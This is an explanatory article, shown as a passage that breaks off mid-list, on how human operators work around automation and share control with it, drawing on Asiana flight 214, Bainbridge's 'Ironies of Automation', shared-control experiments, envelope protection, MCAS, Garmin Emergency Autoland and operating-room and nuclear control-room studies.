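# How human operators work around automation, and what it does to their control

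## How control is divided between a person and an automatic system

Automation carries out part of a task without continuous input from a person. In airliners, chemical plants, hospitals and cars, it has seldom replaced the person entirely. Someone still sets the targets, watches the result and is responsible for it. These operators often use the equipment in ways its designers did not plan, such as entering a false value, switching off a function or acknowledging a warning without reading it. Researchers call these practices workarounds. Whether a workaround gives the operator more or less control depends on how the operator and the machine shared control to begin with, as an airliner's descent illustrates.

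An air traffic controller clears a flight to a lower altitude. One pilot dials the new altitude into a panel and the other checks it. The flight management computer, which stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, calculates where to start descending and how fast, and sends those targets to the autopilot. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the parts of the wings and tail that steer the aircraft, to meet them, and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. The pilots make few control inputs themselves and compare what the aircraft is doing with what they expected.

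### When the mode is not the one the pilot has in mind

The effect of dialling in an altitude depends on the mode, the setting that determines the automation's target and how it responds to a given input. On the Boeing 777, the "flight level change" mode makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude the crew has selected, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets. The same button therefore starts a climb if the selected altitude is above the aircraft and a descent if it is below.

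On July 6, 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a 777 on a visual approach to San Francisco, lost track of what the automation was controlling. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the accident report by the US investigators, the NTSB, says the aircraft was well above the normal 3° glidepath five nautical miles from the runway, and the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had selected 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. Because the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed. The aircraft slowed, sank below the glidepath and struck a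 seawall, and three passengers died.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) had described this pattern fifteen years earlier. It defines a mode error as an action that would suit one mode but is made while the device is in another. The error happens when a person has lost track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. Some mode changes are indirect, meaning that the system makes them itself as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. Crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and hardly ever from the displays. Flight 214 fits this closely. The unwanted climb was obvious and the pilot reacted at once, but HOLD produced nothing so abrupt. At 500 feet the airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, so a quick glance would have shown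 the right number even though the speed was still dropping.

Manual flight can still involve automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator to airlines, defines it as flight in which a pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust, and other systems may stay engaged. The autopilot can be off with the autothrottle on, or the reverse. The FAA therefore advises airlines against ranking these combinations as "levels" of automation, except when everything is on or everything is off. Some aircraft also have envelope protection, software that resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft past set limits, so a pilot flying manually may not have full control.

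### Acting, approving and watching

A pilot who flies by hand acts, and if she stops, nobody steers. Someone who must approve each action leaves the proposing to the machine: a change to the stored route, for instance, typically stays provisional until a pilot presses a key to execute it. Someone who watches and may intervene is in the opposite position, because the action goes ahead unless she stops it. An inattentive approver therefore costs time, while an inattentive watcher can cost the aircraft. (An approver who presses the key out of habit offers about as much protection as a watcher who is looking elsewhere.)

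The same pilot can have different roles for different parts of the job. After disconnecting the autopilot, the pilot of flight 214 was controlling pitch himself and thought he was monitoring speed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that he believed the automation would resume controlling speed and that an automatic feature would in any case guarantee a safe minimum. But nothing was controlling the speed, and the automatic feature did not work in HOLD mode.

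The FAA recommends that pilots hand over control in a three-step exchange, in which one pilot says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the words and looks to confirm. "There must never be any doubt as to who is flying the aircraft," its guidance says. When an autothrottle stops controlling speed, however, a word changes on a display. Airlines often ask pilots to call such changes aloud, and the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides record that the pilot flying did not call out flight level change when he selected it. A call might have helped, but a pilot can read out "HOLD" correctly and still wrongly expect that mode to protect his speed. A recommendation on mode awareness published by the FAA instead emphasizes understanding what a mode will do next.

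### Authority, ability and responsibility

The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US regulation, makes that pilot directly responsible for how the aircraft is flown and gives him or her the "final authority" over it. Authority here means what a person may decide, and responsibility means what the person must answer for. The rule does not address practical ability, which requires the skill, information and time to carry out a decision, and a machine that can still respond. The FAA's guidance requires each pilot to be fully aware of the flightpath and fully capable of flying it by hand, but this requirement does not itself give pilots that ability.

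The crew of flight 214 became aware at about 200 feet that the aircraft was low and slow, but began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet. They still had the authority to do so, but not the ability, because the aircraft no longer had the performance. Having the ability without the final authority is ordinary and harmless. On most descents, a first officer can fly as well as the captain, but the captain still has the final say.

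Responsibility is harder to assign. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures, all by the crew. Its contributing factors include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Experienced 777 pilots apparently knew the problem well enough to call it the "FLCH Trap", after the label of the flight level change mode, but the pilot who needed to know about it did not. This partly excuses him, but at 500 feet the thrust was at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have held the glidepath. Asiana's procedures called for abandoning such an approach, and the crew did not need to understand the autothrottle's HOLD mode to recognize that.

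Besides this crash, there are other cases in which operators had the authority to intervene but not the ability. The Singaporean regulator CAAS describes a review of 50 cases of trouble with flight deck automation, in all of which the pilots were unable to return the aircraft promptly to its intended path. It blames poor training and system knowledge, and automation that did not suit the situation. These cases cannot show how often pilots fail to recover promptly, because they exclude flights on which the crew corrected the problem in seconds. They do show that a legal right to intervene can be of little use when a pilot needs it.

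Full decision authority is the power to determine what happens, along with the information, time and means to use that power. The crew of flight 214 still had most of this authority at 500 feet but almost none by 100 feet. Meaningful human control is enough control for people to direct an outcome and answer for it, and accounts of it differ on how much decision authority a person needs.

### What counts as a workaround

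A workaround is a departure from the designed or prescribed use of a system, made to get the work done, so a mistake is not a workaround. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from the Australian regulator, recounts how in 2009 a first officer preparing to leave Melbourne mistakenly typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes for an Airbus A340 that weighed 362.9. The calculated lift-off speed was far too low, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before it climbed away. A pilot who deliberately enters a false figure to make the computer do something useful is working around it, although the software cannot distinguish this from a mistake.

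It helps to sort workarounds by what the person changes.

- The equipment. Operators relabel, cover, move or add to the switches and screens of their control station. Changing the equipment or its settings to fit the work is system tailoring; changing one's own way of working to fit the equipment is task tailoring.
- The inputs. A crew that wants to start down early can tell the flight management computer to expect a stronger tailwind than the forecast gives. The computer then calculates an earlier descent, correctly, from a false premise.
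- The automation's state. The operator picks a different mode or switches something off. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.
- The response to a safety check. Plants have long made operators keep a log so that they will pay attention, and Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The log is complete and the check has not taken place.

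A single act can fall under two of these. CASA describes the pilots of a Learjet who deliberately flew too low and ignored the terrain warning. One of them said "ah, shut up", and they disabled the system moments before the crash that killed all nine people on board. By ignoring the warning they refused the check, and by disabling the system they changed the automation's state so that it could not repeat the warning.

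Training departments, airlines and individual pilots told Woods and Sarter about their policies, recipes and private tricks for working with clumsy automation. Many of these simply restricted the use of some feature. One pilot's remark was, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Woods and Sarter credit these adaptations for how rarely poor design leads to accidents. Their quotations are paraphrases gathered in conversations and studies over several years, so they are good evidence that the practices existed but poor evidence of how common each one was.

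Some departures are officially approved. The federal rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority also lets that pilot deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, to the extent an emergency requires. An airline that forbids a troublesome mode has approved a departure from the manufacturer's design. The operators on the night shift apparently had no such approval. Approval is a poor guide to safety, because an airline can adopt a bad policy and a pilot's private habit can be a good one. It matters more because it helps an organisation know about departures. Approved ones appear in a manual, where somebody can examine them, while others may be discovered only after an accident.

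Sources disagree about how much departure from procedures to tolerate. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) treats comprehensive written procedures as the basis of safe operations. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of its own remedies, including procedures, would work without that variation. The two positions are closer than they look, because procedures are still useful even if someone has to notice when one does not fit the case at hand.

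### Bainbridge's argument

The human operator needs skill, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to remove it. Her paper is mostly about process plants.

A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible, which is mostly the predictable part of the work. The operator is left with tasks that were not chosen to suit a person, and these amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

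Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for long enough becomes something like a novice again. When the process swings, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. He takes over only when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than average. His knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get one, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

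People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

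In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. This need is hard to see in the first generation of supervisors, because they learned to do the work by hand and still rely on those skills.

Bainbridge's argument is about mechanisms, is supported by a handful of studies, and depends on conditions she states herself. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it can shut down automatically, and the operator's lost skill matters little. Where failures unfold within a few seconds, a person cannot respond fast enough, and if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. The argument is strongest where failures are rare and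 the process has to keep going, as in her example of an aircraft in flight. According to FAA guidance, airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small portion of total flight time, usually just take-off and landing.

One remedy she proposes is to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The night-shift operators who switched their plant to manual when the managers were away were doing much the same thing without asking permission.

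## Sharing control with an autopilot: takeover, supervision and blending

When a failure takes an aircraft beyond what its autopilot can handle, the autopilot usually disconnects, and a pilot who has been watching has to take over at a very difficult moment. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe three arrangements that might work better. All are forms of shared control, in which a person and an automatic system both influence the same task, either in turn or at the same time.

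- Takeover. The autopilot flies until something breaks, and then the pilot flies. The pilot steps in when the aircraft is running short of control, without waiting for the autopilot to disconnect.
- Supervision. The autopilot keeps flying after the failure, and the pilot gives it one or two numbers that it lacks, such as an estimate of how badly the damage has weakened the controls.
- Blending. Both act at the same time, and the aircraft responds to a combination of the two.

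Eraslan and colleagues tested takeover and supervision but left out blending because nobody had shown that it was relevant to sudden failures. Blending is common in research on cars and robots, though, and is the easiest of the three to write down.

### Blending two commands

Suppose that the pilot and the machine each call for an angle of the same control surface. The simplest blend is a weighted average:

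u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and a is the machine's share of authority, between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the pilot flies alone, and at a = 1 the pilot's input has no effect. If a is 0.4 and the pilot commands 10 degrees while the machine commands 0, the control surface moves 6 degrees.

A driver's control depends heavily on who sets the split of authority between driver and automation. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research on cars and describes three arrangements: designers fix the split in advance, the driver adjusts it by hand, or software adjusts it continuously according to the driver's state. In the third, a driver can lose authority without touching anything.

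Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, developed a software rule for sharing control of a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole. The machine's share of authority is a = 1 − P, where P is the estimated probability that the machine will fail. The machine has a stored position for the hole and its designers' estimate of the error in that position. Far from the hole, P is close to zero and the machine has nearly all the authority. When the arm is one standard deviation of that error away from the stored position, a is about 0.84, and at the stored position a is 0.5. The operator can see the real hole through a camera, so authority shifts towards the person where the machine's information is worst. With this rule, the task could succeed with position errors more than five times as large as the arm could tolerate alone.

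The rule depends on an accurate P, which the designers supply. If the hole can be further off than they assumed, the machine keeps too much authority for too long. Their formula for several independent kinds of failure can also set the authority wrongly, because it multiplies the probabilities together. Two possible failures with a 50% chance each give a = 0.75, while one alone would give 0.5. Adding a way to fail therefore increases the machine's authority, when it should reduce it if either failure would ruin the job.

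Averaging the driver's and the machine's steering can also cause a collision that either would have avoided alone. If the driver swerves left around an obstacle while the machine steers right by the same amount, at a = 0.5 the car goes straight into it. A driver who understands the averaging rule can work around it. If a is 0.5 and the machine's steering input is zero, turning the wheel twice as far produces the intended angle. This workaround stops working properly as soon as a changes.

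In many designs, the person and the machine both apply force to the same wheel or stick, so the person can feel what the machine is doing. Owan and colleagues' control device pulls the operator's hand towards the machine's planned path like a spring, with a stiffness that increases from 10 to 75 newtons per metre as *a* rises from 0 to 1. The operator can tell from a weak pull that the machine's plan is unreliable at that point.

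Force feedback affects whether and how an operator can override the machine. On a shared steering wheel, a driver who disagrees with the machine can push harder. Eraslan and colleagues mention an experimental system that adjusted the strength of its guidance according to how tightly the operator gripped the control. If the machine acts on the vehicle without going through the wheel, the driver has nothing to push against and has to disengage the machine to override it. The robot arm combines the two designs. An operator who overpowers the spring changes only u_human, which is still averaged with the machine's command.

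### How much control is left

An actuator is the motor or hydraulic jack that moves a control surface, and it can only move the surface so far. Eraslan and colleagues base both takeover and supervision on how much of that travel remains:

c = 1 − |u| / u_max

The command is u, the actuator's limit is u_max, and the remaining capacity is c, which is 1 when the surface is at rest and 0 when the actuator is at its stop.

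In an invented example, an aircraft's elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, can move at most 10 degrees either way. A manoeuvre that needs 7 degrees leaves c = 0.3. If damage halves the elevator's effectiveness, the same manoeuvre needs 14 degrees, but the actuator stops at 10 and no capacity remains. The elevator now has only the effect that 5 degrees had before the damage, and if a gust pushes the nose the wrong way, the autopilot cannot move the elevator any further to correct it.

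Remaining capacity could give early warning of the hidden, growing faults that worried Bainbridge, because c falls while the flightpath still looks normal.

A pilot can get some capacity back by asking for less. A slower climb or a gentler turn needs a smaller deflection. In the supervisory arrangement, the pilot controls this trade with a single number, μ (the Greek letter mu). The designers mark off the last part of the actuator's travel as a reserve, a quarter of it in the tests. When the autopilot calculates a command u_auto that goes into the reserve or beyond, the software replaces it with:

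u = (u_auto + μ × u_reserve) / (1 + μ)

Here u_reserve is the angle at which the reserve begins, and the formula is written for a positive command. In the example, the reserve begins at 7.5 degrees and the damaged aircraft's autopilot calculates a command of 14 degrees.

- With μ = 0 the command stays at 14 degrees, and the actuator sits at its stop.
- With μ = 1 it falls to 10.75 degrees, which is still past the stop.
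- With μ = 4 it falls to 8.8 degrees, and c recovers to 0.12.
- With μ = 20 it falls to about 7.8 degrees, and c recovers to about 0.22.

But the aircraft will lag further behind its target. At 8.8 degrees, the damaged elevator has the same effect as a healthy one at 4.4 degrees, compared with 5 at the stop and 7 for the manoeuvre as planned.

The software also has to lower the target, or the autopilot would treat the shortfall as an error and call for even more deflection. How far the software lowers it depends on how much of the command it withheld. Eraslan and colleagues call this graceful command degradation, and they let the pilot decide how much to allow. That seems sensible, since whether a slower climb is good enough depends on what lies ahead of the aircraft.

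### Testing takeover and supervision

Fifteen people took part in the takeover experiment with a severe failure, and three took part in a version with a mild one. The subjects included an airline pilot and flight instructor with 2,600 hours of experience, but the others were mostly university students. The larger group's average age was about 23. They used a laptop and an ordinary joystick to try to keep a blue ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving orange circle.

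The subjects read a briefing, asked questions and watched the experimenter demonstrate the task, then flew three 90-second practice runs. The real runs lasted 180 seconds. Each subject flew each condition only once, so that practice would not distort the results.

Each run began with the autopilot in control. The severe failure made the simulated aircraft respond more sluggishly and 0.2 seconds late. A sound signalled the subject to take over. It came at the moment of failure in one condition and 5.5 seconds later in another. In the third condition, it came when remaining capacity was changing unusually fast, defined as a smoothed measure of its rate of change moving three standard deviations from normal. This happened 1.1 seconds after the failure.

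| Who flew after the severe failure | Tracking error | Capacity score | Jump in error at the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | 8.92 | not given |
| Person, alerted 5.5 s late | 383 | 6.84 | 216 |
| Person, alerted at once | 354 | 6.80 | 82 |
| Person, alerted by capacity | 348 | 7.06 | 26 |

People did better than the autopilot in every condition, with an average tracking error 27% lower when the alert followed capacity. The difference between 348 and 354 is too small to be meaningful, given standard errors of about 15. The capacity scores are higher than the published formula can produce, so only their order is informative, and even that should be interpreted carefully. The autopilot kept the most capacity but had the worst tracking error, because it didn't use its actuators effectively.

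The last column compares the error in the ten seconds before the failure with the error in the ten seconds after it. Subjects who got the late alert had control for only about the last three of those seconds, so their score mostly measures the failing autopilot. In the other two conditions the subject was flying for most of the ten seconds, and the handover was smoother when the alert came a second after the failure (a jump of 26) than when it came immediately (82). This did not recur with the mild failure, where the jumps were 196, 209 and 203. Tracking error there fell from 408 with the autopilot to between 217 and 259 with a person flying. With only three subjects, both results are weak evidence.

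A larger problem is that the subjects heard an alert, so they did not have to notice the failure, or watch a capacity gauge and decide when to step in. Eraslan and colleagues present the experiment as a validation of their model of how a pilot perceives trouble, but the model only determined when the alert sounded. The test shows that a timely alert helps people who are waiting for one. It removed the difficulty seen on Asiana flight 214, where nobody noticed that HOLD had left the speed uncontrolled. The autopilot was also a weak comparison because its fixed settings could not adjust to a changed aircraft. Although the paper reports that the experimenters randomized the moment of failure, it lists 50 seconds for all three severe conditions.

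Ten of the same people then took part in the supervision experiment. This time the autopilot always flew the simulated aircraft, a more detailed model of an F-16 fighter, and the subjects used the joystick's lever only to set μ between 1 and 20. Two successive failures cut the effectiveness of the control surfaces to 20% and then 15% of normal. A sound and a line on the screen announced each failure, and the line's colour showed how severe it was.

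In training, the experimenters had told the subjects the best value of μ for a single failure of each severity. The subjects had then practised with pairs of failures, for which those values no longer worked.

With the subjects' settings, the simulated aircraft followed its targets more closely, kept more capacity and relaxed its targets less than under any of three autopilots working alone. One autopilot, which kept adjusting its own settings, handled the first failure but repeatedly ran out of travel after the second. The other two failed to respond to the second failure.

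Results were better still when the autopilot also received an estimate of the damage. Eraslan and colleagues attribute this to a "situation aware pilot", but the software supplied the estimate automatically. The estimate had an error of 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 of effectiveness left after the second failure. For the "situation unaware pilot", the experimenters reran the simulation with the same people's values of μ but without the estimate. The experiment therefore suggests that even a rough estimate of damage is valuable, but it did not test whether a pilot can produce one.

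One of the competing autopilots used the same μ rule as the subjects, but with μ fixed at 50, far outside the range the subjects could choose from. An autopilot with μ fixed at, say, 10 would have been a fairer test of whether a person needs to choose μ.

The experiments included only one airline pilot, which is too few to generalize from, and the students worked at a laptop with no radio to answer, no other instruments to check and no danger. Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step and ask for more subjects, a range of piloting experience and realistic simulators. They also did not compare takeover with supervision, so the experiments do not show which is better.

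### Safety drift

Any system that adjusts the machine's authority relies on measurements that the machine may be affecting. Uzun and Yildiz (2026) show in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* how this can defeat a safety check.

Their example is workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. Software sets an upper and a lower bound on workload and allows the machine to help as long as the pilot's workload stays between them. The lower bound is needed because a pilot with too little to do can lose track of the flight. The bounds have to change with the task, since a hard manoeuvre takes more work than level flight. An earlier method by the same two researchers calculated the bounds from the actual state of the aircraft, which the machine is also helping to fly.

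Suppose the assistance is faulty and pushes the nose further and further off target while the pilot works to counter it. The software recalculates the bounds from the altered flight, so they shift too. The workload still passes the check, so the assistance keeps pushing. A speed limit set from the average speed of traffic would have a similar flaw, because it would rise if every driver sped up.

To remedy this, Uzun and Yildiz calculate the bounds from a simulated flight that the machine cannot affect. During the real flight, the software runs a model of the same pilot and aircraft with no assistance. A further limit keeps the real flight from departing too far from the simulated one. At every moment, the software applies whatever assistance is closest to the machine's command and within all the limits. Zero assistance is always within them, so the software can always fall back on leaving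 the pilot to fly alone.

They simulated an F-16 tracking a changing pitch angle, with four faults in the assistance: a steadily growing push, a command stuck at one value, a reversed command and a command amplified 35 times. Without the protection, these faults made tracking error 7.5% to 76.7% higher than if the pilot had flown alone. With it, the error ranged from 13.3% lower to 11.1% higher. But the protection also removed more than half of the benefit of fault-free assistance, which cut tracking error by 30.2% without the protection and by only 12.9% with it.

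The tests used an equation in place of a human pilot, and the imaginary flight used the same equation. A real pilot would not match it so exactly. The tests also covered only faults in the assistance. If the elevator had lost half its effectiveness, the bounds would still have been calculated for an undamaged aircraft. The remedy is therefore unproven outside the simulation. The diagnosis is better supported, because the problem it describes requires only a check whose limits move with the thing being checked.

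### Limits that block and limits that resist

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority at the edge of safe flight. Both build fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers process the pilot's commands before they reach the control surfaces. On an Airbus in normal operation, envelope protection blocks commands that would exceed its limits. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. If the pilot pulls it fully back, the wings produce close to the most lift available without a stall, the sudden loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to resist at about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

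Blocking saves the pilot a difficult judgement. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull all the way back at once, without wondering how close the aircraft is to stalling. If the system only resists, the pilot has to find the limit by feel, in a hurry, and may stop short or go past it. Blocking also catches simple mistakes, such as letting the bank steepen while attending to something else.

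The case for limits that resist a pilot's command rather than block it is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and an aircraft can usually withstand more than its normal limits. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive at about twice the load the aircraft was meant to meet in service, and landed it with a damaged tail. They might have died if a limit had blocked their command. But the example is weakened by how the dive began: the crew let the aircraft roll out of control, which a bank limit might have prevented.

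A better argument against blocking is that sensors fail. In 2008 a faulty unit on a cruising Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data about the angle at which the wing was meeting the air. In response, the flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. When the data are false, the computers apply their limits in the wrong place, and perhaps only the pilot can tell.

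Letting operators override the machine doesn't solve this by itself. Uzun and Yildiz cite MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a fixed share of authority and faulty sensor data led to repeated unwanted interventions. MCAS tilted the whole tailplane to push the nose down, and pulling back on the control column, the most natural response, did not stop it. Pilots could counter it with the trim switches, but it would then act again, and to end the cycle they had to cut the power to the tailplane's motor. Two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died.

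Blocking the pilot's input is the better policy when the pilot is wrong. When the sensors are wrong, it is better only to resist the input, so that the pilot can still override the computer. The policies overlap in practice, because Airbus computers drop some protections when they detect unreliable data, and crews have sometimes disabled protections themselves. It is hard to tell from accident rates which policy is better, because the two makers' fleets differ in many other ways.

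### When the machine takes control from the pilot

Envelope protection limits what a pilot can command. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system goes further and flies the aircraft itself. When 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

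The developers arrived at 1.5 seconds by having test pilots fly towards terrain and rate how anxious the remaining time made them. They wanted to avoid "nuisance" activations, where the system acts before the pilot thinks it necessary. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled them up too early would spoil the mission and lose their trust. Pilots told the researchers that the system does not act sooner than they would. Because it takes control only after a pilot who was able to act would have done so, there is little room for conflict between them.

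The researchers studied 15 test pilots, all of whom had flown the system during its long development, so their views are only indirect evidence of how ordinary F-16 pilots see it. Some people in the Air Force were not in favour of the system, believing that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak" and that a good pilot would not need it.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is for a pilot who cannot act at all. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself after a long period without pilot input, after unstable flight, or after a loss of cabin pressure. If cabin pressure is lost, another function first takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet, and Autoland starts if nobody has switched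 that function off by then. Autoland begins to manoeuvre up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start. A pilot can cancel it at any time with the autopilot disconnect button.

According to the same notice, Autoland has no information about other aircraft and will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that it will not change its route on a controller's instructions. Everyone else therefore has to keep clear of the aircraft, which is reasonable because otherwise nobody would be flying it.

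Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a trade press report, recounts that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent function and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots deliberately left the system on. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

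Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, cited cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin system as the reasons. It said that the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over. The binary function bears directly on shared control because the crew could only hand Autoland the whole flight or cancel it. They could not, for example, let it fly while they chose the airport.

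The crew gave up some control of the radio. As the aircraft approached, an automated voice told the tower that there was "pilot incapacitation", which was false. The pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency, where another crew heard someone talking about lost cabin pressure through what sounded like an oxygen mask. The Air Current, another trade publication, reports a recording in which a pilot describes this restriction and someone else says the system won't let them switch unless they cancel Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and cleared it to land on any runway.

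Leaving Autoland on was a workaround, because the flight manual limits its use to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation. It was probably lawful, given the pilot in command's emergency authority, but it is harder to say whether it was wise. According to The Air Current, the FAA and its European counterpart let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for an airliner's automatic landing system. Garmin had argued that a flight whose pilots are incapacitated has little chance of ending well, so even an imperfect system is a great improvement. That argument doesn't apply when two healthy pilots are at the controls. The pilots may still have been right to leave it on, because flying by hand in an oxygen mask, in icing conditions and among mountains, is also risky.

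The public account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, and they had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its article. The FAA was investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes the NTSB as still gathering information to decide whether it would also investigate. By June 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), more than 2,000 aircraft carried the system, and Garmin said it was learning from the event.

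The crew could still cancel Autoland, but they had little information to help them decide when to do so. The flight manual supplement describes the system only in general terms and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing and go around. A Garmin executive told The Air Current that the company had designed Autoland to work even if the crew could do nothing, and had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want from it. The publication concludes that if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for using the system, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise it.

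## How operators alter their controls and displays

The crew of the King Air could cancel Autoland, but they could not change what it showed them. People who work with the same equipment every day can often alter it. They rearrange screens, change alarm limits, label switches and bring in their own devices. When they cannot alter the equipment, they change their routines instead. Fitting the equipment to the job may give them more control, depending on what they change and who uses the equipment next.

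### A new monitor in the operating room

An anaesthetist in heart surgery keeps the patient unconscious and watches measurements such as blood pressure to decide when to give drugs or fluid. In many of these operations, a heart-lung machine takes over from the patient's heart and lungs for a time, which is called cardiopulmonary bypass. The anaesthetist has a lot to do when the patient goes onto the machine and when he comes off it, and usually less in between.

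Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed the introduction of a highly integrated monitoring computer. They followed physicians' use of it through 22 heart and chest operations, most of them with bypass, and used process tracing to reconstruct step by step what people noticed and did. The computer created extra mental and physical work, which tended to come when the staff were already busy.

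Cook and Woods call automation with that timing "clumsy". It can still save effort overall. Suppose a monitor saves an anaesthetist ten minutes of note-taking over a four-hour operation but needs one minute of attention to its menus just as the patient comes off bypass. Her total work falls by nine minutes, so a hospital that looks only at total time will count the purchase as a success, even though the added minute comes when she has no time for it.

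Automation can also interfere with how people cope with a heavy workload. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* raises this danger for flight decks, space stations and control rooms as well as surgery. Experienced people get through busy periods partly by doing some tasks early and leaving others until later, and a device that requires a fixed order of steps prevents this.

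The staff in the study adapted through both system tailoring and task tailoring, as individuals and as a group. An anaesthetist tailors the system when she fixes the screen layout so that blood pressure always appears in the same corner. She tailors the task when she finishes all the menu work before the surgeon starts, so that she won't have to touch the computer later.

In both cases she has an easier time in the operation, but task tailoring leaves the computer as awkward as it was. She has only moved the work of using it to a time when she can manage it, which helps as long as the operation goes in the expected order. If the patient suddenly has to go back onto bypass, she may have to work through the menus at a critical moment, with little practice. A fixed layout holds up better in an emergency, but she gives up most of the flexibility the designers built in. Similarly, the pilots who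 talked to Woods and Sarter managed their automation by refusing to use parts of it.

Task tailoring is also harder for outsiders to notice than a changed screen, because a changed routine looks like ordinary competence. As staff get better at avoiding the computer's demands, the hospital has less reason to suspect a problem with the computer.

The study covered one device while staff were learning to use it, which is a good time to see people adapt. The staff were also doing real operations, not laboratory tasks. But 22 operations cannot show how much of the trouble would have gone away with practice, or whether the tailoring affected patients.

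### Making signals stand out in a control room

For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000), Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and colleagues studied operators in the control rooms of two nuclear plants during normal operation. They concluded that monitoring was difficult because operators had to find and pursue the relevant signs against a noisy background, rather than spot a faint abnormality against a quiet one. Bainbridge had worried about a different difficulty, that of operators who must watch a process in which almost nothing happens.

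The noise arises because somebody in a large plant is usually repairing or testing something, which causes odd instrument readings and alarms for reasons that everyone on shift already knows. An alarm light looks the same whether a leak or a technician set it off. The finding doesn't refute Bainbridge, whose half-hour limit came from experiments in which very little happened, but it means that keeping an operator awake and looking at the panel would solve only part of the problem.

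The operators dealt with the noise by changing the interface ahead of time. Mumaw and colleagues describe several strategies, listed here with an invented example of each.

- Making important information more salient. An operator leaves open the glass door of one chart recorder in a row of closed ones, so that everyone who walks past looks at it.
- Reducing meaningless change. A pump under repair keeps setting off an alarm, so he widens the alarm's limits until the repair is finished.
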